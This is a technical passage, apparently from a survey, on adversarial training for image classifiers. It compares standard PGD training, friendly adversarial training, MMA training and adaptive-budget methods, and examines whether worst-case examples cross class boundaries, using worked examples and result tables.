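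They also found that a model can lose its resistance to an attack with fewer steps as it learns to resist one with more. A ResNet-50 on SVHN reached almost 100% accuracy against PGD-6 after the seventh lesson, but training against PGD-9 reduced this to below 10%. This would be impossible if the longer attack were finding the true worst case.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, made the idea of a strong attack more precise. Their first-order stationary condition measures how much further an attack could expect to climb from its current point, $x^k$, given the slope there:

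$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\|_1-\left\langle x^k-x^0,\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\right\rangle,$$

where $x^0$ is the original image. The first term is the gain in loss, on a straight-line estimate, from moving every value from its original position to the best edge of the budget. The second is the part of this gain that the current perturbation already accounts for. If a colour value began at 128, now stands at 134 and has an upward gradient, it has 2/255 of room left, and it contributes that room multiplied by the strength of its gradient. At 136 it contributes nothing. The total is zero when PGD has nowhere left to climb, so a lower c means a more complete attack. It doesn't measure crossover, because an attack can stop climbing on either side of the boundary, and any point with a zero gradient also scores zero.

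Wang and colleagues found that PGD reached low values of c more easily early in training than later, and took this as a sign that the model was overfitting to strong examples. To test this, they replaced PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final model became more robust. They then designed a dynamic version of training that stops each attack once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and declines to zero by epoch 100, so the attacks grow more complete as the model improves. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, including their test of Cai and colleagues' curriculum.

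| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer, curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight-layer, dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet, curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet, dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

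On the small network, dynamic training improved both robustness and clean accuracy, the latter by almost 6 points. On the wide network, it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. This pattern fits Mądry and colleagues' view that much of the lost accuracy comes from insufficient capacity. The curriculum lost almost 10 points of clean accuracy on the wide network and 4.5 points of accuracy under C&W.

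Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples, introduced too soon, prevent a network from learning useful features or push it towards needlessly complex ones. Their results support weaker attacks early in training, but they recommend strong attacks in the later stages, where more complete attacks were associated with better final robustness. Their convergence proof also supports strong attacks. Its bound on how far training stays from a stationary point of the worst-case loss includes an error proportional to the largest c that the trainer allows, and further training doesn't remove this error. However, the proof assumes that the loss has a single smooth peak inside each cube, which is doubtful for a deep network.

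### Boundary distortion in single-step training

Researchers have observed distorted boundaries most clearly in FGSM training, where the distortion accompanies catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) links this overfitting to the exclusive use of full-size perturbations, which leaves the model untrained on the points between the original image and the end of the step. As the perturbation to a photograph of a cat grows, the model may predict "cat", then "dog", then "cat" again near the edge of the budget. This explains how a network can withstand FGSM but fail completely under PGD.

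Wong, Rice and Kolter had described the problem a year earlier in *Fast is better than free* (2020). When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes each colour value by −ε, 0 or +ε, and the network learns a boundary that is robust only at those values. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks the change during training by comparing perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM length. Larger perturbations fooled the model more often at batch 60, before the collapse, but smaller ones did by batch 780, after it.

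Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the single FGSM direction but chooses the perturbation size separately for each image. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) compares this remedy with other single-step methods at larger training budgets. Plain FGSM collapsed, with or without a random start, so it gained nothing from a larger budget. Kim and colleagues' method did gain, but it was less robust than SEAT, the paper's own method. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives a reason why one size may not suit every image. Its experiments sorted CIFAR-10 images by gradient strength and trained on each group separately. The groups with the strongest gradients collapsed first as the step size grew.

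This result is a good argument against perturbations of a fixed size, but supporters of worst-case training can accept it. It doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues, even though both groups object to pushing every image to the edge of the budget. Once the boundary has distorted, the worst case lies in the pocket of "dog" answers between the photograph and the edge. PGD has a good chance of finding that pocket, and training on what it finds would tend to close it. The pocket need not contain any photographs of dogs, so this kind of distortion can occur without crossover.

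He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, instead attribute the collapse to the network learning to recognise information in the perturbation itself, which would make the bent boundary a symptom rather than the cause. They found that some of the network's channels, the units that detect particular patterns, specialise in this information and become dominant, while training suppresses channels that respond to the image's content.

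### Direct measurements of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary in the full 3,072-dimensional space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also calculated how sharply the boundary curves at such points. They drew the boundary on flat slices through the space, which preserve distances within the slice, instead of projecting everything onto a plane.

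Adversarial training flattened the boundary compared with ordinary training, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The paper's results show that it also moved the boundary further from the images, although a sentence in the abstract appears to state the opposite. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The curvature result fits poorly with the idea that the boundary twists around displaced points. It is also surprising because Zhang and colleagues themselves expected a robust classifier to need a more curved boundary.

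One finding does suggest some rearrangement. For eight of the ten classes, adversarial training gave the images a more even mix of neighbouring classes. For deer, the entropy of the neighbouring labels, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose from 1.41 to 1.98. Paiton and colleagues conclude that nearness to a class reflects its meaning less well after adversarial training.

The study doesn't test the crossover argument directly, because it compares adversarial training only with ordinary training. Adversarial training could make the boundary flatter than ordinary training does, but still more crooked than it would be if PGD stopped early. The boundary could also be smooth but in the wrong place. The networks classified all 100 images correctly, so the sample excludes images that adversarial training causes networks to misclassify, where crossover should do the most damage. A direct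 test would apply the same measurements to networks that differ only in when PGD stops, and would include images that standard adversarial training gets wrong.

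## Training on the least adversarial example that still fools the model

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) differs from standard adversarial training only in when it ends the attack on each image. Zhang and colleagues justify the change partly by arguing that a real attacker gains nothing by making a model's mistake worse, yet the attack in standard adversarial training does so anyway.

### The objective

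For an image x with correct label y, FAT trains on the point

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{k}L(\theta,x',k)\ \ge\ \rho .$$

The constraint compares the loss for the correct label with the loss for the label k with the highest predicted probability. With cross-entropy, the difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If ρ = 0.1, the model must give some wrong class at least $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ times the probability of the correct class. The objective uses the point with the lowest loss among those within the budget that satisfy this constraint.

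For some images, no point within the attack budget fools the model. FAT then trains on the point with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does. The formula omits this rule, but Zhang and colleagues state it in words and build it into their theory.

So if the two methods start from the same weights, they treat an image differently only when the attack fools the model. PGD-10 failed on about 52% of test images against the ResNet-18 with standard training described earlier, and FAT would attack those images in the same way. Near the start of training, when almost every attack succeeds, the two methods differ on nearly every image.

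### Early-stopped PGD

Finding the exact minimum is as hard as finding the exact maximum, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a modified version of PGD called PGD-K-τ. It works as follows:

1. Start from the unmodified image.
2. Check the model's label for the current image. If the label is wrong and τ is 0, stop and return the image.
3. If the label is wrong and τ is above 0, subtract 1 from τ.
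4. Take one ordinary PGD step.
5. If the attack has taken K steps, return the image. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose K is 10, the step size is 0.007 and the budget is 0.031, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The model first misclassifies the image after the third PGD step and stays wrong at every later step. The table shows what happens to this image for three values of τ.

| PGD steps taken | Largest possible change | Model's label | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
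|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | continue | continue | continue |
| 1 | 0.007 | right | continue | continue | continue |
| 2 | 0.014 | right | continue | continue | continue |
| 3 | 0.021 | wrong | **return** | τ becomes 0, continue | τ becomes 9, continue |
| 4 | 0.028 | wrong | – | **return** | τ becomes 8, continue |
| 5 to 9 | 0.031 | wrong | – | – | τ falls to 3, continue |
| 10 | 0.031 | wrong | – | – | **return** |

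With τ = 0, the attack returns an image that uses about two thirds of the budget. One extra step raises this share to 90%.

If the fourth step restored the correct label, the version with τ = 1 would continue until the next mistake or the tenth step, because τ counts only the steps taken from misclassified points. When τ equals K, the algorithm can't reach this limit early, so it always completes all K steps. Users of Zhang and colleagues' published code can therefore reproduce standard adversarial training by setting τ to the number of PGD steps.

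Early-stopped PGD departs from the objective in three ways. It takes the first misclassified point it reaches on a single path, although another part of the cube may contain one with a lower loss. It also moves in jumps, so how far it overshoots the boundary depends on the step size. Finally, Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but the first is a distance in colour values and the second is a difference in losses, and the conversion between them depends on how steeply the loss rises around each image.

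The third departure concerns images the model misclassifies before any attack. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a cat a 5% probability of being a cat. The objective calls for a nearby version on which the model is only narrowly wrong, which requires changing the photograph to lower the loss. PGD-K-τ only takes steps meant to raise the loss. With τ = 0, it returns the photograph unchanged, so the model receives ordinary training on that image.

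### Computation and rising difficulty

PGD-10 computes ten gradients per image in every pass through the data. Early-stopped PGD computes s + τ, up to a maximum of ten, where s is the step at which the model first misclassifies the image, provided the model stays wrong after that step. The image in the table takes three gradients with τ = 0, four with τ = 1 and ten with τ = 10. An image that the model misclassifies from the start takes none with τ = 0, and one that it classifies correctly throughout the attack always takes ten.

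If half of the images survive all ten steps and the other half fail at the third, the attack with τ = 0 averages 6.5 passes per image. Adding one pass for the weight update gives 7.5 passes instead of 11, about a third fewer. This shortens training only if the software drops finished images from the batch. Otherwise the whole batch keeps running until its most resistant image is finished, and in a batch of 128, at least one image will probably need all ten steps.

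Zhang and colleagues counted the gradients computed over 100 epochs of training on three networks, ranging from an eight-layer network to a WRN-34-10. FAT needed clearly fewer than standard adversarial training, and it needed the fewest at smaller values of τ. The count rose during training, with a small jump at epochs 60 and 90, when they divided the learning rate (the size of each weight update) by ten. They took the rising count as a sign of growing robustness, since PGD needed more steps to fool the network.

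The same process also strengthens the attacks during training without a preset schedule. At first the model misclassifies most images, so with τ = 0, training is close to ordinary training. As the model learns the classes, an attack needs one step to fool it, then several. The model also classifies more images correctly through all K steps, and those images receive the full attack. If it resisted PGD on every training image, FAT would be the same as standard adversarial training. Curriculum and dynamic adversarial training also begin with mild attacks, but their designers have to decide when to strengthen the attacks.

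FAT still needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that once τ passed about 2, robust accuracy stopped rising while clean accuracy kept falling, and they recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3. They also suggest raising τ during training, which their code supports, but this brings back a kind of schedule.

The examples get harder in the sense that the attack needs more steps to fool the model. When the attack succeeds on an image, the loss need not rise, because the attack still stops close to the boundary. FAT doesn't train the model on the high-loss points further out until the model has corrected its milder mistakes on PGD's path.

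### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhang and colleagues support FAT with an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is another name for the robust error. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,L^{*}(\theta,x,y),$$

where L* is the loss that FAT targets. If some point within the budget fools the model, L* is the lowest loss among all such points, plus ρ. If none does, L* is the highest loss within the budget. The theorem requires a loss that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong. Cross-entropy qualifies after division by 0.69, because a wrong answer means that the correct class has a probability of at most one half.

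We can check the bound one image at a time. If an image has a mistake within the budget, it contributes 1 to the risk, and L* is at least 1 because every mistake, including the mildest, has a loss of at least 1. If it has no such mistake, it contributes 0, and L* cannot be negative. So L* is never smaller than the image's contribution, and averaging over all images gives the bound.

Replacing L* with the maximum loss would also give a valid bound, but usually a looser one. Consider again the cat that has a probability of 0.45 at the early-stopped point and 0.01 after the full attack. After division by 0.69, the losses are 1.15 and 6.64. The image adds exactly 1 to the risk, so the milder loss is much the closer estimate. This is the sense in which the FAT bound is tighter. (The advantage can disappear when the model is only narrowly wrong even at the worst point, since adding ρ to the lowest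 loss may then exceed the highest.)

The check on single images never used the clean loss, the first term of the theorem. The published proof shows why. It begins by splitting the robust error into the natural error and the boundary error, and replaces the natural error with the clean loss. It then replaces the boundary error with the probability that some point within the budget fools the model. But that probability is the robust error itself, so the penultimate line amounts to

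$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,x,y)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}},$$

which is true of any model and any loss that is never negative. The clean-loss term is pure slack. Zhang and colleagues label it as the part "for standard test accuracy", but the bound holds just as well without it, and basic FAT doesn't train on it separately.

Both terms become useful if the clean loss applies only to images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and L* applies only to the rest. The sum is still an upper bound, because the first group accounts for the natural error and the second for the boundary error. It also corresponds more closely to FAT with τ = 0, which leaves misclassified images unperturbed and attacks the others.

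Even the repaired bound gives little reason to prefer FAT, because tightness only describes how close the bound is to the robust error for a fixed model. The tightest possible bound is the robust error itself, which has no useful gradient to train on. Training needs a quantity whose gradient leads to better models, and a looser bound can be better at that.

The toy model from the discussion of Danskin's theorem, with a loss of 1 + θ at A and 0.8 − θ at B, shows that L* can jump as the weights change. At θ = 0, B is the milder of the two mistakes, so L* is the loss at B (ignoring ρ), and FAT raises θ to reduce it. When θ passes 0.107, the loss at B drops below 0.69 and B no longer fools the model. A is now the only mistake, so L* jumps from 0.69 to 1.11. The next update on A lowers θ again, and B soon returns as a mistake. L* can jump whenever training removes the mildest mistake and leaves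 a worse one, whereas the maximum loss changes continuously with the weights.

In a real network, the remaining mistake may be easy to fix in a later round, and FAT depends on this being true often enough. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this, and it applies only to the exact points in the objective, not to those that early-stopped PGD returns.

### Lowest loss or shortest distance

"Least adversarial" can also mean the smallest change that fools the model, and this may pick out a different point from the lowest loss. Suppose an attacker can turn a photograph of a cat into a mistake at two places:

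| | Distance from the photograph | Probability of "cat" | Highest wrong class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Point B | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

With ρ = 0.03, both points satisfy FAT's constraint, and FAT's objective selects B because its loss is lower. A search for the smallest change would select A. The loss is higher at A because the model spreads its probability over many classes there, not because A is further past the boundary. Early-stopped PGD might return either point, depending on its path, but it often behaves more like a search for a small change because it starts at the image and moves outwards.

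Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, built a method on the shortest distance. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to increase each image's margin directly, up to a limit $d_{\max}$. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j),$$

where $d_\theta$ is the margin and β sets the weight of images that the model already gets wrong. Those images have no margin to extend, so they receive ordinary training.

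The margin is hard to optimise because finding it requires a search that changes whenever the weights do. Ding and colleagues' central result avoids this difficulty by using the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The C&W attack maximises this difference, which is zero at the decision boundary. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that brings the difference to zero. Updating the weights to lower the difference at δ*, with a suitable step size, increases the margin.

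A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the lead is 100δ − 2, which reaches zero at δ = 0.02. If an update lowers the whole line by 0.5, the lead at 0.02 becomes −0.5, and the line now reaches zero at δ = 0.025. The boundary has moved outwards by 0.5/100 = 0.005, the reduction in the lead divided by the slope. The same reasoning works in thousands of dimensions if the shortest perturbation is unique and the functions are smooth. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker version for networks with ReLUs.

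In practice they replace the lead with a smoother quantity that counts all the wrong classes together:

$$\log\sum_{j\ne y}\exp f_j(x+\delta)\;-\;f_y(x+\delta).$$

The soft logit margin loss equals log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so it reaches zero at p = ½. With ten classes, the model can still be right at that point, because the remaining probability may be split among the nine other classes. MMA training therefore slightly underestimates the margin. The loss's gradient has the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so training can use cross-entropy at the chosen point. Since p = ½ there, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 0.5, compared with almost 1 for an example the model misclassifies with high confidence.

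To find the point, the algorithm stores a perturbation length for every training image. It runs PGD at that length, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where p = ½, moving inwards if the attack fooled the model and outwards if it didn't. Suppose the stored length is 0.020 and the attack fails. The outward search might find the crossing at 0.023. That point becomes the training example, and 0.023 becomes the stored length for the next round. Images whose margin exceeds $d_{\max}$ are left out of the attacked part of the batch.

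When no perturbation of an image within the budget fools the model, FAT trains on the worst point inside the budget, while MMA searches beyond it for the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues usually set $d_{\max}$ above the budget they would use in standard adversarial training.

Training only on the points near the boundary made the loss so flat around each image that it was hard to find those points with PGD. MMA training therefore gives the unmodified image a weight of one third and the attacked one two thirds, which makes the loss steeper and easier to search. Its results thus reflect some ordinary training on unmodified images as well as the choice of attack.

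### When a fixed budget works on the margin

Ding and colleagues also analysed how standard adversarial training affects the margin. Suppose the largest lead an attacker can give a wrong class within the budget is λ₀, and an update lowers it. The attacker then has to move the input at least as far as before to reach a lead of λ₀. The effect on the margin depends on where the boundary was before the update.

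- If the budget equals the margin, λ₀ is zero, so the distance to λ₀ is the margin itself, and training increases it.
- When the budget is smaller than the margin, the model is still right at the worst point and λ₀ is negative. The distance to λ₀ is then a lower bound on the margin. Training raises that bound.
- When the budget exceeds the margin, the attack succeeds and λ₀ is positive. The distance to λ₀ is now an upper bound on the margin, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the margin grows.

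In this last case the margin can shrink. For example, if distance is measured in units of 1/255 and the lead at distance δ is δ − 5, the margin is 5 and the lead at the budget of 8 is 3. Suppose an update changes the lead to 0.625 × (δ − 4). The lead at distance 8 falls to 2.5, which is an improvement by the measure standard training uses, and an attacker now has to go to 8.8 to reach a lead of 3. But the boundary has moved from 5 to 4, so the image is easier to attack.

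FAT differs from standard training only on the images in this last group, where standard training has no firm connection to the margin. It moves these training examples closer to the boundary and runs the same attack as standard training on the rest. This is a better theoretical argument for FAT than Theorem 1, and it doesn't depend on crossover.

This argument is only partial, because the MMA guarantee applies to the nearest boundary point and FAT's objective may choose another. In the cat example, reducing the loss at B doesn't increase the margin if the boundary at A stays where it is. A larger margin also doesn't always raise robust accuracy. An image whose margin grows from 1/255 to 3/255 is still just as vulnerable to an attack with a budget of 8/255. An advocate of worst-case training could reply that the trainer should care about the whole budget, and that many small increases in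 margin may be worth less than a few that extend it beyond the full budget.

Ding and colleagues looked for the predicted effect by measuring the margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using straight-line distance between images. By the end of standard adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while others had margins well above 2.5. After MMA training with a limit of 3.0, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%. They concluded that standard adversarial training increases the margins of easy images and neglects those of hard ones. The result fits the theory, but misclassified images have a margin of zero, so part of the difference may come from better accuracy on the training set, which MMA's inclusion of clean loss would help.

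In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues varied the timing of the attack. Standard training with a budget of 24/255 ended near the 10% accuracy of random guessing, but the network learned when the budget rose steadily from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs. Both networks faced the same full-size attack after that, so its size alone cannot explain the failure. The theory predicts this result, because a new model's margins are tiny and a large budget exceeds almost all of them. The result is stronger evidence for using mild attacks early in training than for stopping PGD at the first mistake throughout.

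### Other ways to decide when to stop

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) calls some of them "early stopping adversarial intensity", to distinguish them from the more familiar early stopping, which ends the whole training run before the model overfits. Some of the methods below end the PGD run early, while others run every step but give each image its own perturbation budget.

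*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) introduced a perturbation budget for each image that can rise or fall. *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) grows every image's budget from zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) stops the attack at a set level of difficulty. Sitawarin and colleagues developed this method independently of FAT, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as support for their own formulation. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lets the perturbation grow until the loss reaches a fixed value.

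| Method | What ends the attack on an image | What limits the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | K steps | One budget for all images |
| FAT | The first mistake and τ further steps, or K steps | One budget for all images |
| MMA | A search finds the point where the correct class has a probability of ½ | A maximum length; images with margins above $d_{\max}$ are not attacked |
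| Balaji and colleagues | K steps | The image's own budget, which rises if the model survives a larger attack and falls if it fails at the current size |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | The example reaches a level of difficulty that rises during training | One budget for all images |
| Cheng and colleagues | A fixed number of steps | The image's own budget, which grows after a failed attack and otherwise stays the same, up to a cap |
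| Yu and colleagues | The loss reaches a target ρ | A budget that grows during the attack, up to a cap |

Yu and colleagues describe all the earlier methods here except standard training as stopping PGD once the model makes a mistake. This is accurate for FAT, whose training examples lie just beyond the decision boundary, but too simple for the others. Balaji and colleagues, for example, first try an attack slightly larger than the stored budget, then one at the stored budget, and keep the larger size at which the model still classifies the example correctly. Once the budgets settle, many of their training examples should therefore lie just inside the boundary, where the model is still right.

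Their method also takes more computation than FAT, because testing the sizes adds one or two PGD runs per image before the run that produces the training example. It needs a warm-up, usually ten epochs with the same budget for every image, because a new network's predictions are random and would cause all the budgets to collapse. After the warm-up, images that the model misclassifies without an attack enter training unmodified, as in FAT with τ = 0.

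Cheng and colleagues avoid the extra runs by using the same attack to update an image's stored budget and to produce the training example. The attack uses a size slightly above the stored budget. If it fails to fool the model, the budget grows to that size. Either way, the attacked image goes into training. The stored budget never shrinks, even if the boundary later moves closer to the image.

A model gives two classes equal probability for an image on the boundary between them, yet standard training and FAT both train it towards complete confidence in the original class. Cheng and colleagues also soften the label in proportion to the image's budget, moving part of the target probability from the correct class to a random mixture of all classes. If the moved part is 0.3, the target for the correct class averages 0.73 with ten classes. At a point where the model gives the correct class a probability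 of 0.45, the size of the gradient on that class's score drops from 0.55 to an average of 0.28. Their method therefore weakens training near the boundary through both the label and the attack, and a comparison with FAT would need to separate the two effects.

Yu and colleagues' objective is similar to FAT's, but it has no fixed budget and selects the lowest-loss point whose loss is at least ρ, whether or not the model misclassifies it. Their usual target of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class, and with ten classes the model may be right or wrong at that point. An image whose loss starts above the target goes into training unmodified. For the others, the algorithm raises the budget from zero by 2/255 at a time and takes up to three PGD steps at each size. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that starting from zero makes the search slow. The algorithm also needs a cap,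 because some images never reach the target even when the attacker may change every colour value completely.

As the model improves, an attack limited to 8/255 produces lower and lower losses, which Yu and colleagues blame for robust overfitting. Their method drops the fixed budget, so unlike FAT, it can strengthen the attack as the model improves, provided the cap is high enough. The attack becomes weaker on vulnerable images and stronger on resistant ones. However, training failed to converge when the target loss ρ exceeded 2.2, just below the loss of 2.30 that a ten-class model incurs by giving every class the same probability.

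## Do worst-case examples really enter another class's territory?

Every successful attack moves an image across the current model's decision boundary. The crossing does no harm if that boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose a half-trained model labels part of the cats' region "dog". An attacked cat that lands there is still among cats, and training on it corrects the mistake. The crossover argument of Zhang and colleagues holds only if the attacked cat crosses the true boundary between cats and dogs, or at least lands among the dogs in the training data.

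### A one-dimensional example

Let each image be a single number, with one class at −1 and the other at +1, and take the true boundary to be 0. The model multiplies the input x by a weight w and predicts the class at +1 when the result is positive. With a budget of ε, the worst-case logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is the same for both points:

$$\log\bigl(1+\exp(-w+\varepsilon|w|)\bigr).$$

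Suppose first that the budget is 1.5. If w is positive, the attacker moves +1 to −0.5 and −1 to +0.5. The two points swap sides, and the loss is log(1 + exp(0.5w)). If w is negative, the model has the classes the wrong way round, and the attacker increases the loss further by pushing the points outwards to 2.5 and −2.5. Both losses exceed 0.69, the loss at w = 0. The best solution to the min-max problem is therefore w = 0, which makes the model ignore its input and give each class a probability of one half. Adding an adjustable threshold doesn't help.

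Stopping the attack early would help here. At w = 1, the worst-case point at −0.5 pulls the weight down with a strength of 0.31, compared with only 0.03 for a point that stops at −0.05, just past the boundary. With the weaker pull, a model that already has the classes the right way round would keep classifying the unmodified points correctly for much longer.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, draw a similar picture, with a single point at 1 and budgets of 0.6 and 1.2. They also prove that for linear classifiers with three or more classes, setting every weight to zero minimises the worst-case loss once the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

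Now suppose the budget is only 0.6 and training has so far put the boundary at 0.7 instead of 0, with a score of 5(x − 0.7). The worst-case version of +1 is 0.4, which is on the correct side of the true boundary. The model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.18 there, so the point would appear well inside the other class on a plot of the model's predictions. It pulls the model's boundary left, towards 0, with a strength of 0.82. The attacked version of −1, at −0.4, pulls it right with a strength of 0.004.

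The least adversarial example is just below 0.7, say at 0.69. It pulls in the same direction with a strength of 0.51. Once the boundary has moved to 0.65, the next example will be just below that, and so on. When the boundary passes 0.4, no change within the budget fools the model, and FAT switches to the worst-case point. Both methods move the boundary to the same place, but FAT does it in smaller steps.

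The two cases differ in whether the budget exceeds half the distance between the classes. If two images are a distance d apart and the budget is below d/2, their cubes of allowed perturbations do not overlap. An attacked image is then always closer to its original than to any training image of another class.

### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched the whole training set for the nearest image with a different label from each training and test image. They measured distance with the same metric as the attacker's budget, on colour values from 0 to 1.

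| Image set | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three training examples, including a duplicate with two different labels. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, also has a few duplicates and noisy images.

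On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels out of 255 in some colour value. The usual budget lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels, so two attacked images from different classes still differ by at least 38 levels in that value. Judging by the training images, then, worst-case examples at this budget do not enter another class's territory in pixel space.

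Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to attacks of size r when every two classes are at least 2r apart. One such classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After an attack of size r, it is at most r from the cat class and at least r from every other class, so "cat" is still the closest class or tied for closest.

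The theorem covers all possible images of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the data sets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 for the 50,000 in the training set. Distance is also a poor guide to resemblance, because a single very different pixel can put two photographs far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that classes can be well separated even though some images are closer to another class than to their own. A good boundary may therefore exist but be hard to learn from the available images.

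The collapse of standard training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to crossover, began at budgets of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. The cubes around the two closest images from different classes don't touch until the budget reaches half the distance between them, which is 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. Overlap in pixel space therefore can't explain where the collapse begins.

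Still, the collapse came earlier on the image set with the closer classes, and at a similar fraction of the half-distance (57% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on SVHN). Two data sets are too few to establish a pattern, and *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes but different robust accuracies. But the one-dimensional example suggests why closeness might matter before any overlap. When w is just above zero, the downward slope of the worst-case loss is 0.5 × (1 − ε). This is 0.5 with no attack and 0.05 at a budget of 0.9, so training starts ten times more slowly even though a perfect solution exists.

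### Mixing inside an unfinished network

Zhang and colleagues can answer the pixel measurements, because they expected the mixing in the network's intermediate layers, where their plots show attacked birds among attacked deer. But an image's position in an intermediate layer depends on the weights, which change during training. Two attacked images that coincide in the seventh layer may be far apart there after another thousand updates, provided that their pixels differ. This mixing is therefore a property of a partly trained model, though it could still harm training, because each update is computed from the model's current weights.

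At the usual budget, most of this crossing seems to disappear by the end of training if the network is large. Yang and colleagues trained a wide residual network, WRN-40-10, on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. Judging by their figures, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images under PGD-10, compared with 44% of the test images. When the network labels an attacked bird correctly, the bird's last-layer scores no longer look like a deer's. They also trained the same architecture with the test images included, as a deliberately unfair check on what a network can represent, and it reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 99.99% under attack.

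So this network could fit the worst-case examples. It performed worse on new images, partly for reasons unrelated to the choice of attack. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. With dropout, the accuracy of TRADES at a penalty weight of 6 rose from 48.58% to 52.32% under PGD-10, and its clean accuracy held. Dropout raised the clean accuracy of standard training by 1.7 points but lowered its accuracy under attack by 0.4 of a point. These results count against the idea that the attacked examples are too mixed to fit, but they don't rule out boundary damage, because a network might fit the attacked training images by bending its boundary in ways that hurt its accuracy on new ones.

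Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for the collapse at large budgets. Yu and colleagues report that at a budget of 40/255, or 0.157, training collapsed on a PreAct ResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, while a WRN-34-10 learned normally. Both networks had the same images and budget, so the positions of the classes in pixel space can't explain the difference. The budget was also above 0.106, so the cubes around the closest pairs overlapped, yet the wide network still learned. Mądry and colleagues' small MNIST networks had failed in a similar way.

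Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that a large budget makes the loss harder to minimise even when a good solution exists. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst-case example jump from one part of the cube to another, which makes the gradient jump too. Their bound on the gradient's jump grows in proportion to the budget. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient jumps at w = 0. With a budget of 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss changes there from −0.8 to −0.2, so the loss keeps falling as w increases past zero. With a budget of 1.5, the slope changes from −1.25 to +0.25, and training gets stuck at zero.

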